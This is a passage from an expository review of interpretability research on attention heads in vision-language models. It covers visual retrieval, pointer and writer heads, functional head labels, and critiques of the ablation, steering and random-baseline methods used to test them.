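In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five heads did little damage, but removing ten did severe damage. Either the heads ranked 6 to 10 matter more than the top five, or the model can compensate for losing a few heads but not ten. With 20 heads removed, it still wrote correctly formatted boxes but put them in the wrong place, so it had not simply lost the ability to produce an answer.

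The researchers chose their score by testing which of eight variants selected the heads whose removal lowered accuracy most. The choice of query positions made the largest difference. Removing 20 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B left accuracy at 51.1% when the heads were selected by attention from the prompt, and at 20.4% when they were selected by attention from the answer. However, when only five heads were removed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selecting them by attention from the prompt lowered accuracy more. Removing visual retrieval heads lowered RefCOCO accuracy more than removing OCR heads or localization heads.

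The selected heads also matter for tasks other than writing coordinates. Removing the same 20 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its accuracy on Spatial457, a test of reasoning about objects in rendered scenes, from 78.2% to 36.9%. On CountBenchQA, a counting test, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 74.5%. When 20 random heads were removed instead, accuracy was 76.4% on Spatial457 and 89.6% on CountBenchQA.

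Which heads matter also seems to depend on the underlying language model. Magma-8B and a version of LLaVA-NeXT both build on Llama 3 but have different image encoders. Chanho Park and colleagues removed from each model the heads at the positions they had identified in the other. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 0.0% in Magma and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT.

This intervention removes a head's output, so it shows that the models depend on what the selected heads write, but not what that information is. The researchers say that attention mainly captures where visual evidence comes from, not what a head extracts from it. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) re-examines such scores and the random controls used to test them.

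### Heads that point to the relevant image

Junsung Park and colleagues measured both where heads attend and what they write on the same task, using the 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Each prompt contained five or six photographs separated by unrelated passages of text. One question was "Which caption best describes the image above that contains zebra?" Only one photograph showed a zebra, but all four captions mentioned zebras, so the model had to find the right photograph to choose the right caption. The models answered 85.5–91.3% of these questions correctly.

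For the attention criterion, the researchers used the last token of the final mention of the category, here "zebra", as the query position. They added up the head's attention to each photograph, using approximate weights recomputed from the outputs of the query and key matrices. A head's pointer accuracy is the share of 6,000 prompts in which the right photograph had the largest total.

Chance is .183, because half of the prompts contain five photographs and the other half contain six. The median head scored .198 to .217, depending on the model. The best pointer head was head 10 in layer 21 in all four models, and it scored .866 to .922. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL use the same language model at each size, which explains part of this agreement. Like the shared heads in Magma and LLaVA-NeXT, the agreement suggests that an image-finding head can come largely from the language model.

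The researchers then tested that head on Visual Haystacks, a benchmark with questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" With ten images in the prompt, the head picked the right image 78.7% to 83.6% of the time, without any training for the task. Three models built to match pictures with text scored lower on the same images. CLIP got 57.3%, SigLIP 64.9% and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B 75.1%.

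This is an impressive result for one head, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. CLIP compresses each image into one vector before comparing it with a short phrase, while the head can compare the query with every patch, using vectors that already reflect the whole prompt.

Finding the right image also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The four models answered only 65.9–68.1% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. They may fail to spot the bottle, or they may not make full use of the image the head selects.

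### Heads whose output identifies the image

To measure writing, Junsung Park and colleagues trained a small image retriever for every head. It takes the head's mixed value vector $r$, which has 128 numbers, at the same query position. Each candidate image has a vector $e_i$, the average of its image tokens as they enter the language model. Two trained matrices, $F$ and $G$, map both kinds of vector into a common space of 256 dimensions, and the retriever picks the image with the highest cosine similarity:

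$$s_i = \cos(F r,\; G e_i)$$

Training adjusts only $F$ and $G$ and leaves the VLM unchanged. $F$ and $G$ are trained much as CLIP is trained to match images with captions. Heads with high retrieval accuracy are writer heads. Unlike in Head Pursuit, their outputs don't have to resemble words.

The test used 1,200 images, none of them seen by the retrievers in training. Chance was about .001, while the best heads scored .472 to .595 and the median head .077 to .101. These figures are not comparable with pointer accuracy, which involved only five or six candidates. Another test required finding the right zebra among zebras cropped from other photographs. The top 100 heads succeeded in 42–48% of cases, with chance at 6–9%, so their outputs contain information beyond the object's category.

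Pointing and writing are clearly related, since their rankings share 35 to 47 of their top 100 heads, while two unrelated rankings would share about 9. But more than half of the best pointers are not among the best writers. Even among heads with pointer accuracy between 0.30 and 0.40, writer accuracy was about four times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. The value matrix presumably accounts for much of this variation.

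### Which of these heads does the model need?

The researchers divided the selected heads into three groups: those in both the pointer and writer top 100s, those only in the pointer top 100, and those only in the writer top 100. They set the outputs of 5 to 30 heads from one group to zero while the model processed the question from the first named object onwards. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of heads drawn at random from the whole model.

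Removing the shared heads did the most consistent damage across the four models. Removing pointer-only heads had a smaller and less reliable effect, and removing writer-only heads was hardly different from removing random ones. The researchers repeated the experiment on a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with clearer results. The last three columns give the change in accuracy on Visual Haystacks, in percentage points, compared with removing random heads:

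| Images in prompt | Unaltered accuracy | Heads removed | Shared | Pointer-only | Writer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1% | 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| | | 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 5 | −10.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| | | 30 | −15.6 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 63.7% | 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| | | 30 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

The drops in accuracy are smaller with more images, partly because the unaltered model's accuracy is already closer to chance and has less room to fall.

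The random heads were not matched by layer to the shared heads, which are concentrated in the middle layers. The pointer-only heads are a better control because most of the top pointers are also in those layers. They also help test whether removing the shared heads does more damage simply because those heads are better pointers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first five shared heads ranked 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 as pointers, and the first five pointer-only heads ranked 4, 5, 7, 8 and 12. The two groups are therefore close in pointing ability, yet removing pointer-only heads in that model did little more damage than removing random ones.

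One of the four models, InternVL3.5-8B, is an exception. When the prompt contained at least five images, removing 25 or 30 of its pointer-only heads did at least as much damage as removing shared heads. A head outside the top 100 writers may still write information the model needs, which the retriever couldn't recover or which concerns something other than the identity of the image.

The published lists of heads give some independent evidence that the shared heads matter. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 11 of the 20 visual retrieval heads that Chanho Park and colleagues selected on RefCOCO are among the 35 heads that both point and write. In InternVL3.5-8B, 13 of the 20 are among the 47 shared heads. In either model, a random set of 20 would include fewer than one on average. Many of the heads whose removal was so damaging therefore also carry information about the image in their output, even though Park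 and colleagues selected them by attention alone.

### Information that the model may not use

A retriever can identify the image from the outputs of writer-only heads, but removing these heads makes little difference to the model's answers. This is possible because the retriever is trained to find that information, whereas the model's later layers are fixed. Suppose one of the 128 numbers in a head's output is 0.01 for one photograph and 0.02 for another, while the others depend only on the wording of the question. A retriever can learn to multiply that number by 1,000 and ignore the rest. The later layers may multiply it by almost zero, so it has almost no effect on the answer.

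A head can pick up such a trace without being a good pointer. Junsung Park and colleagues found that writer-only heads send two to four times as much attention to the right image as random heads in the same layers, although this isn't enough to put them among the top 100 pointers. They also rebuilt each head's output from only some of the tokens it attends to. Average writer accuracy was .322 to .341 with only the right image's tokens, about the same as with the full output, but .126 to .190 with only the text tokens. Most of the information therefore comes directly from the image tokens rather than from text tokens that had already picked it up.

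The ablation doesn't prove that the model doesn't use this information. Several heads may write the same information, so the rest can compensate when some are removed, or the model may use the information in tasks other than these yes-or-no questions. Removing the shared heads first and then the writer-only heads could test for backups. If the writer-only heads are backups, removing them should do much more damage after the shared heads are gone than while they are still in place.

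## Do heads specialise in kinds of task, such as perception, recall and reasoning?

Some researchers have looked for heads that serve a whole function, such as recognising objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic, rather than a single concept such as colour. A label like "reasoning head" is harder to check than "colour head", because there is no list of reasoning words and the label depends on how the researcher divided up the tasks.

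Removing heads can ruin a model's arithmetic even if those heads do something generic, such as copying words or keeping to the requested answer format. To tell specialised heads from generic ones, you need to remove each set of heads and test the model on every task. Removing specialised heads causes a large loss in performance only on the matching task, while removing generic heads causes one on every task.

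### Eight labels for the steps of an answer

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3n. They had GPT-4.1 split questions from existing visual reasoning benchmarks into subquestions, each labelled with one of eight functions. Three functions mainly involve vision: low-level reception (colour, shape, size), high-level reception (objects and scenes) and recall of visual knowledge. The others are extracting information from text, recalling knowledge in language, maths, inference and decision-making. After human annotators checked the results, 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions remained.

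One question shows a table of medical cases and asks for the odds ratio. Its four subquestions require reading the numbers (high-level reception), recalling the formula (language knowledge), calculating 400×400/(100×100) = 16 (maths) and picking the matching option (decision-making).

To match heads to functions, the researchers trained a probe, here a simple linear classifier, for every head and function:

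1. The model answers a subquestion, with the main question and the earlier steps in its prompt.
2. Another language model picks the most informative tokens of the answer, and the researchers average the head's output over them.
3. They append the average output of all heads in the same layer.
4. The probe learns to tell correctly answered subquestions for one function from an equal number for the other functions.

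A head's score is the probe's accuracy on new subquestions, where guessing would give 50%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads scored above 90%. Maths heads were spread through the network, while inference heads were more common in later layers.

A high score means the head's output differs between functions, but the head may not perform the function itself. For example, a head that copies whatever word the answer needs next would write numerals during maths and nouns during perception. A probe could easily identify it as a maths head, although every function uses it. Jiang and colleagues checked that the subquestions for different functions don't differ systematically in phrasing or length, but they report no such check for the answers, which supply the probe's input. In both examples the paper prints in full, the decision-making answer begins with the option letter "B".

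In step 3, half of the probe's input is the same for every head in a layer, so a head can score well because of the other heads in its layer. The rankings also changed noticeably when the researchers left the main question or the earlier steps out of the prompt, but they hardly changed with a different random seed or number of answer tokens.

### Masking the labelled heads

Jiang and colleagues then took the top 10% of heads for each function and multiplied their values by 0.001, which almost removes their output. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random heads. These are the percentages of high-level reception answers that passed an automatic check of wording and meaning:

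| Model | Random heads masked | High-level reception heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.5 | 73.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.8 | 76.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 67.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 38.7 | 21.2 |

The effect was largest in the smaller Qwen model, where masking the maths heads left no correct maths answers, according to a language model acting as judge, compared with 65.9% after masking random heads. In the larger Qwen model, 72.6% of maths answers passed the automatic check with the maths heads masked, about the same as the 72.9% with random heads masked. The Gemma models lost more performance than the others when random heads were masked, but some of their functions still depended heavily on the selected heads. In Gemma 3n E2B, 8.6% of visual recall answers passed with the visual recall heads masked, compared with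 62.6% with random heads masked. Gemma's selected heads attended more to the image, while those of Qwen and InternVL attended more to the text.

The paper describes the differences from random heads as statistically significant in nearly all cases, but 11 of its 48 p-values are above 0.05.

Results on outside benchmarks were also uneven. The researchers masked the maths heads on 200 questions from Clevr-Math, which asks arithmetic questions about rendered objects. Accuracy fell from 93% to 13% in InternVL3-8B and from 70% to 59% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but rose from 20% to 29% in InternVL3-2B. On OK-VQA, which asks questions about photographs that require outside knowledge, masking the high-level reception heads changed accuracy by at most three points in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy fell from 54% to 7%. These results don't support the paper's statement that performance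 dropped significantly in all models.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Jiang and colleagues also replaced the selected heads' outputs with outputs recorded during a different function, such as replacing maths heads' outputs with those from visual recall. For language recall, this did more damage than masking, leaving 10–13% of answers correct, compared with 57% after masking. For maths it did less damage, leaving 17–37% correct, compared with 2% after masking. The paper gives no results for replacing random heads' outputs, so we don't know how much of this damage any mismatched signal would have caused.

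One published example suggests that masking heads can cause a general breakdown. A model correctly answered a question about a stop sign, but when its heads for understanding text were masked, it wrote only "Your answer here", apparently a placeholder from the prompt. An automatic judge would count that as a failure of language understanding.

### What happened to the other functions?

Jiang and colleagues masked the heads for one function while testing another, for example with language recall and visual recall. They report that masking the matching heads reduced performance significantly more than masking the heads for a different function. This is the right kind of comparison, but the paper shows the results only in a figure, without a table of losses for all eight functions.

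It does give numbers for a related experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers masked the heads for an early step and measured accuracy on later steps, using only subquestions that the model had originally answered correctly. The model got 17% of the maths subquestions right with the language recall heads masked, 22% with the text extraction heads masked, and 27% with the low-level reception heads masked. So heads with different labels all seem to matter for maths.

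The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy, in which arithmetic depends on earlier perception and recall. This is plausible because the model was given its own earlier answers in this experiment, so a wrong formula would spoil the calculation. But masking generic heads would produce the same result. Masking the recall heads while giving the model the correct earlier answers could separate the two explanations. If its arithmetic recovered, the hierarchy would be the better explanation; if not, the maths step itself would need these heads. A comparison with random heads would also help, but the published table doesn't include one.

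Jiang and colleagues also report that 18% of the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B serve more than one function. If the selections are the top 10% for each function, this is less overlap than expected by chance, since about a third of the heads chosen in eight independent random selections would appear in more than one. However, the probe tends to reduce overlap because its negative examples come from the other functions, so a head that responds in the same way to two functions scores lower for both.

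### Heads that carry the image into the answer

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* introduces head attribution, which scores heads without assigning them a function. The researchers asked ten VLMs to name the main object in a photograph. To block a head, they replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 images, so the head could still process the text but received no information specific to the photograph.

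Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score in 80% of cases, perhaps because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore blocked a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph, and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

$x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The score $\pi$ is the logit of the correct answer, scaled to be 0 when all heads are blocked and 1 when none are. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the head's estimated contribution. The formula has no terms for interactions between heads, yet it explained 77–92% of the variance on average, depending on the model.

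The researchers then tested the ranking by keeping only the top heads and blocking the rest. Head attribution needed fewer heads to reach a score of 0.8 than rankings by image attention or by single-head blocking. When the researchers blocked the top heads instead, they had to block many more to push the score below 0.2, especially in larger models, which suggests that the models have backup heads.

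Some heads contributed for almost every photograph and seem to be a general route from image to text. Others contributed only for certain objects, so they seem specialised by content. Similar heads tended to contribute for photographs of the same object, and this was also true for sketches and clip art.

Neither finding shows whether heads specialise by kind of task, because every prompt asked for the main object. The researchers tried nine rewordings of the question, and the coefficients barely changed, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.97 to the originals. Those figures could serve as a benchmark for comparing different tasks. If questions about colour or number on the same photographs gave similarities near 0.95, the same heads would be carrying visual information whatever the question, while much lower values would point to heads for particular functions. The researchers leave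 such comparisons to future work, and the method needs a lot of compute, about 0.8 GPU hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Four tasks on the same photographs

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) compared four tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same 12,000 photographs for each task. The models answered a question, read text in a marked box, wrote a caption, and picked out the matching caption from a list (retrieval). Apart from the box, only the instruction changed, so differences between tasks can't come from using different photographs.

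To score a head $h$ for task $t$, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured the loss in the task's own metric, $P_t$:

$$S_t(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[P_t(\text{intact}) - P_t(\text{head } h \text{ replaced})\right]$$

Only a few heads had high scores. For all four tasks, these heads were most common in the middle layers, which the researchers call a shared backbone. Retrieval relied somewhat more on early-to-middle layers, and reading and captioning on middle-to-late ones.

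Two tasks can use the same layers without using the same heads, though. The paper doesn't provide the cross-function test for heads, because it doesn't report how many individual heads are important for several tasks, or what happens to one task when the heads for another are removed. It also scores heads one at a time, which can underestimate the importance of heads that have backups.

### From heads to neurons

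Wang and colleagues used these heads to find important neurons in the feed-forward layers. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. The dot product of that addition with the direction of the correct answer, built from the unembedding rows of the answer's tokens, gives the neuron's contribution $c_i$. The researchers then replaced each important head in turn and measured how much the contribution fell:

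$$I_i = \sum_h \omega_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; c_i - c_i^{(h)}\right)\right]$$

Here $c_i^{(h)}$ is the contribution with head $h$ replaced, and $\omega_h$ gives more weight to more important heads. A neuron therefore ranks high if it supports the right answer and depends on the important heads to do so.

The researchers used the top 30 heads in LLaVA and the top 25 in Qwen to select the top 1% of neurons for each task. Masking these neurons lowered performance by 18.4% of its original value in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen, averaged over the tasks. When they used random heads to select the neurons, the losses were 6.9% and 11.6%, so the head scores helped to locate important neurons.

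The paper does publish cross-task results for neurons. This table shows the percentage loss in Qwen after masking neurons that were in the top 1% for only one task. Negative numbers mean the model improved.

| Selected only for | Questions | Reading | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Reading | −3.4 | 9.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Captions | 2.4 | −3.8 | 7.4 | 0.1 |
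| Retrieval | 2.0 | −2.7 | −2.9 | 1.8 |

The large losses are on the diagonal for three of the four tasks, and for all four in LLaVA, which is good evidence of task-specific neurons. However, some shared neurons mattered more: masking those selected for both question answering and retrieval lowered Qwen's question-answering accuracy by 26%. The researchers tested each shared group only on the tasks it was selected for, so these neurons could also be needed for the other tasks.

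Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much a neuron's task label depends on the data. All their photographs had annotations for written text, and the neurons that mattered most for captioning were also selected for reading text and answering questions. When they covered up the text, masking this group lowered Qwen's caption score by 7.7% instead of 16.1%. The loss from masking neurons shared only by captioning and question answering rose from 6.1% to 13.3%, so hiding the text changed which neurons mattered most for captioning the same photographs.

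### What did steering the neurons gain?

Finally, the researchers tried to improve the models by scaling the most influential shared neurons for each task. They learned a separate factor for each neuron from 2,000 photographs, left all the original weights unchanged, and penalised large changes in the model's predictions. The scores below are out of 100, using the standard measure for each task:

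| Task | LLaVA: original | LLaVA: steered | Qwen: original | Qwen: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 65.2 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| Reading | 57.6 | 60.2 | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| Captions | 12.9 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Retrieval | 93.3 | 96.3 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

Learning factors for random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.3 points, so the choice of neurons mattered. The gains were smaller on other datasets, where the same factors raised the average score by 0.5 points in LLaVA and 0.3 in Qwen.

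These improvements come from changing neurons, and the heads were used only to find which neurons to change. The improvements are also small, and a much cruder change matched one of them. Qwen's question-answering accuracy also rose to 69.1% when the researchers masked the 1% of neurons whose on-off pattern was least predictable, which was a baseline in their ranking experiment.

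## How much do the tests for specialised heads prove?

Researchers tested gaze heads by redirecting their attention and visual retrieval heads by removing them. The studies used different tasks, and each relied on a single random set of heads for its main comparison. This left unclear whether either type of head would pass the other's test, and how much random sets differ. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag ran both kinds of test on the same heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and also varied the score used to select the heads.

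### Twelve versions of one score

Kadir and Sonntag started from the attention-to-a-region score behind both earlier studies and varied three things:

- **The type of question.** An ordinal question gives a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?"). A referring question names an object ("Find the truck.").
- **The positions whose attention they read.** These were the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer.
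- **The images.** These were strips of six comic panels or strips of six photographs from COCO, a standard collection.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions. All the options come from the studies of gaze heads and visual retrieval heads, so the published scores are among the twelve. For each version, the researchers took the 100 heads with the highest scores out of 1,152. They then changed one thing at a time and counted how many heads stayed on the list:

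| What changes | Heads shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Images | median 84 (78–91) |
| Type of question | median 55 (35–79) |
| Positions read | median 49 (36–79) |

All these lists overlap more than unrelated lists would, since two unrelated lists would share about 9 heads. But two teams could study the same model with the same images and publish lists that differ by half, just because one reads attention from the last token and the other from the question. More data wouldn't fix this, since the lists from two halves of the data were almost identical.

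### A score for steering and a score for masking

For the steering test, the researchers put four photographs in a grid and asked a multiple-choice question with one option per photograph. They read the probabilities of the four answer letters and rescaled them to sum to one. To steer a set of heads $S$ towards a photograph, they shifted the heads' attention scores as in the gaze-head study, by +10,000 for that photograph and −10,000 for the rest of the image. The steerability score is

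$$\text{steerability}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the correct option, $d$ is a random wrong one, and the arrow means steering the heads towards that option's photograph. In an invented example, the model gives the correct answer, "bus", a probability of 0.70 when the heads attend to the bus and 0.45 when they attend to a dog, so the item scores 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. Any preference the model already had for "bus" cancels out. A negative score means that steering pushes the answer away from the photograph the heads attend to.

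For the masking test, the researchers subtracted 10,000 from the heads' attention scores for every image token, so the heads could attend only to words. They asked which of four things a picture shows, once with a matched picture of the correct option and once with a mismatched picture of something not on the list:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(P(c) - P(c \mid \text{mask } S)\big)_{\text{matched}} - \big(P(c) - P(c \mid \text{mask } S)\big)_{\text{mismatched}}\right]$$

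Masking one set of heads lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.883 with matched pictures, but raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 with mismatched pictures. The score is therefore 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

The second term is meant to cancel out general damage to the model, but it can cancel little of it, because with a mismatched picture the model is already close to guessing among four options and damage can barely lower its accuracy. Kadir and Sonntag recognised this problem and also masked sets of heads chosen to cause general damage, such as three whole layers or 400 random heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025.

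### Which heads passed?

These are the scores for all twelve sets, with comics first and photographs second in each cell:

| Question | Attention read from | Necessity | Steerability | Steerability of random sets (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Last token | −0.009 / −0.002 | −0.003 / 0.159 | −0.039 / 0.092 |
| Ordinal | Question | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.139 / 0.169 | 0.061 / −0.056 |
| Ordinal | Answer | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.033 / 0.073 | −0.079 / 0.025 |
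| Referring | Last token | 0.002 / −0.002 | −0.303 / −0.132 | 0.303 / 0.257 |
| Referring | Question | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.173 / 0.148 | −0.086 / 0.147 |
| Referring | Answer | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.078 / 0.102 | 0.173 / 0.084 |

The evidence is clearest for the heads found by reading attention from a referring question. Their necessity scores lie 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the mean of 250 layer-matched random sets. These gaps are so large partly because masking random heads has almost no effect, so the random sets' scores vary little (standard deviation 0.007). The effect is very reliable but moderate in size, since the model still gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.88 when these heads could not attend to the picture. The 100 heads that attend most to images in general had a necessity score of −0.002, so attending strongly to the picture does not make a head necessary.

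None of the last-token sets, including the gaze-head version, beat its random sets on necessity. Another experiment may explain this. Masking the strongest set only at the question and answer options had as much effect as masking it everywhere, while masking it only at the last token had none. The model seems to move visual information into the words of the question first, where the last token can pick it up. Gaze heads could therefore still matter for what they read from those words. They may also matter more when the model writes a description than when it picks a letter.

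The necessity result for referring questions also held in two other Qwen models, each tested against 20 random sets. The failure of last-token heads is less general. In Qwen3.5-9B, the gaze-head version scored 0.223, about the same as the other sets.

### Steering with random heads

None of the twelve sets steered clearly better than its layer-matched random sets. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The best-placed set scored 0.173, against a mean of −0.086 for its random sets, but 2 of those 20 did at least as well.

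This shows that one random draw of heads is a poor baseline for steering. It doesn't overturn the 83% success rate of gaze heads on comic strips, because describing a panel in free text is a different task from choosing a letter. On 11 other pointing tasks, though, a single random set of heads reached 73% of the gaze heads' steering score.

The strength of the steering may explain much of the result. Adding 10,000 to the target's attention scores before softmax sends practically all of a head's attention there, whatever the head attended to before. A weaker setting preserves differences between heads. Heads in the discovered sets send about 18% of their attention to the image on average, and random heads from the same layers send about 5%. If each head spread this attention evenly over four photographs, a strength of 3 would raise the target's share to about 52% for the discovered head and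 21% for the random one. At 10,000, both shares would be practically 100%, erasing the difference for which the discovered head was selected.

A small pilot by Kadir and Sonntag fits this explanation. At a steering strength of 3, the sets of heads found using referring questions and question tokens scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The gaze-head set found using comics also beat all its random sets, but the one found using photographs did not. The pilot used only five random sets for each comparison, so the researchers treat the results as a suggestion that steering may be specific at weaker settings.

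Most of the other models also had only one random draw per set. In InternVL3.5-14B, for example, the discovered sets had steerability scores of 0.21 to 0.38, and the random draws had scores of −0.18 to 0.14. This gap is less convincing than it looks because single draws ranged so widely in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### How many random sets are enough?

A simple way to compare a selected set with $R$ random sets is to count how many of them, $b$, score at least as high. The rank p-value is

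$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With $R$ random sets, the smallest possible rank p-value is $1/(R+1)$, so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. Basile and colleagues used ten in Head Pursuit, so no single result there could have a rank p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the selected heads beat every random set.

They don't report p-values. They give the median and interquartile range of the ten random sets, which can hide one set that did as much damage as the selected heads. This matters little for the largest effects, such as LLaVA-NeXT losing about three quarters of its accuracy on digits, since similar losses appeared in all four models. But ten random sets are too few to establish a difference of two percentage points.

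Testing many sets of heads at once makes significance even harder to reach. Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve sets and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve. With 20 random sets for comparison, the lowest possible corrected p-value would be 12/21, or 0.57, so they drew 250 random sets for the two strongest sets. This brought both corrected p-values to 0.048. The other ten sets could not have passed the corrected test.

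If removing the selected heads hurts a task more than removing random ones, that also doesn't show that the selected heads are specific to the task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, selected five heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the prompt. On examples not used for selection, removing one of these heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 5% for heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. But removing the selected heads also hurt arithmetic, though less than copying, and in a rerun with more examples, 27% of random sets had at least as large a difference between the two tasks.

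Huang would have missed the damage to arithmetic by relying on accuracy. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right even before any heads were removed, so its accuracy could not fall. The heads would have looked irrelevant to arithmetic and therefore specific to copying. The probability of the right answer, however, can still fall when accuracy is zero.

### What exactly did the researchers remove?

An error in the code that removes a head can change the whole result. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a block of numbers in the attention layer's final output. By that point, the output matrix has mixed the heads together, so the block contains contributions from every head. The correct method zeroes the head's numbers before the mixing. The two methods had no top-five heads in common, and the effects they assigned to the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057).

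Even with correct code, researchers must choose what replaces the head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, also removes the constant part of that output, so the two measure different kinds of importance. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a third option, resample ablation, which uses the head's output for a different, randomly chosen input. This replacement has a normal size but contains information about the wrong input.

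*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) discusses the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Zeroing this head could badly damage the model, even though the head contains no information about the input. Mean ablation would change nothing. The choice between mean and resample ablation often matters less, and *Successor Heads* (2023) found similar results with both for heads that continue sequences.

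Kadir and Sonntag's test is different again because it masks a head's attention to the image but leaves its attention to the text. A necessity score near zero therefore shows only that the model doesn't need what those heads take directly from the image, and the model may still need the heads for other reasons.

### When other parts make up for the loss

Removing a head can also lead researchers to underestimate its effect, because later parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers. When researchers removed one layer, another made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single heads in several model families.

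They compared a head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the change in that score after resample ablation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream grows. Zeroing a head can shorten the stream enough to raise the correct token's score, even when the head was supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the repair of direct effects.

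Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is not a reaction to the damage. In their account, some components always counteract a signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition to it. To test this, they took four language models and weakened, in steps, the few neurons that contribute most to the verdict on true-or-false questions. If backup components switched on only after a loss, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of 81 later components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it.

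Their work also shows why zero is not a neutral value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 on a true statement reverses the signal instead of just erasing it, because 0 is even lower than the value for false statements. Mean ablation would set the neuron near 2.

The evidence for this account is narrow, since it comes mostly from single neurons and one type of question. But Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. A small effect from removing one head is weak evidence that the head does little, whether compensation is a reaction to the removal or was there all along.

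Removing heads in larger groups makes their effect easier to detect, but also increases the risk of general damage. In the study by Kadir and Sonntag, the strongest sets scored only 0.015 to 0.045 on necessity with 20 to 60 heads, and 0.09 to 0.20 with 100 to 160. They found no effect when they removed random groups of 9 to 29 heads from the ones that mattered. Testing only small groups could therefore have suggested that none of these heads mattered.

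### Finding a fact and changing it

People often treat a successful edit as proof that they have found the right place in a model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. It used causal tracing to find where each fact is stored. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer predicts "France". It then restores the original vectors at a few layers and measures how much the probability of "France" recovers.

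The researchers then edited the model to give a false answer, changing one MLP layer at a time with a method called ROME. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer tested, including layers with small tracing effects.

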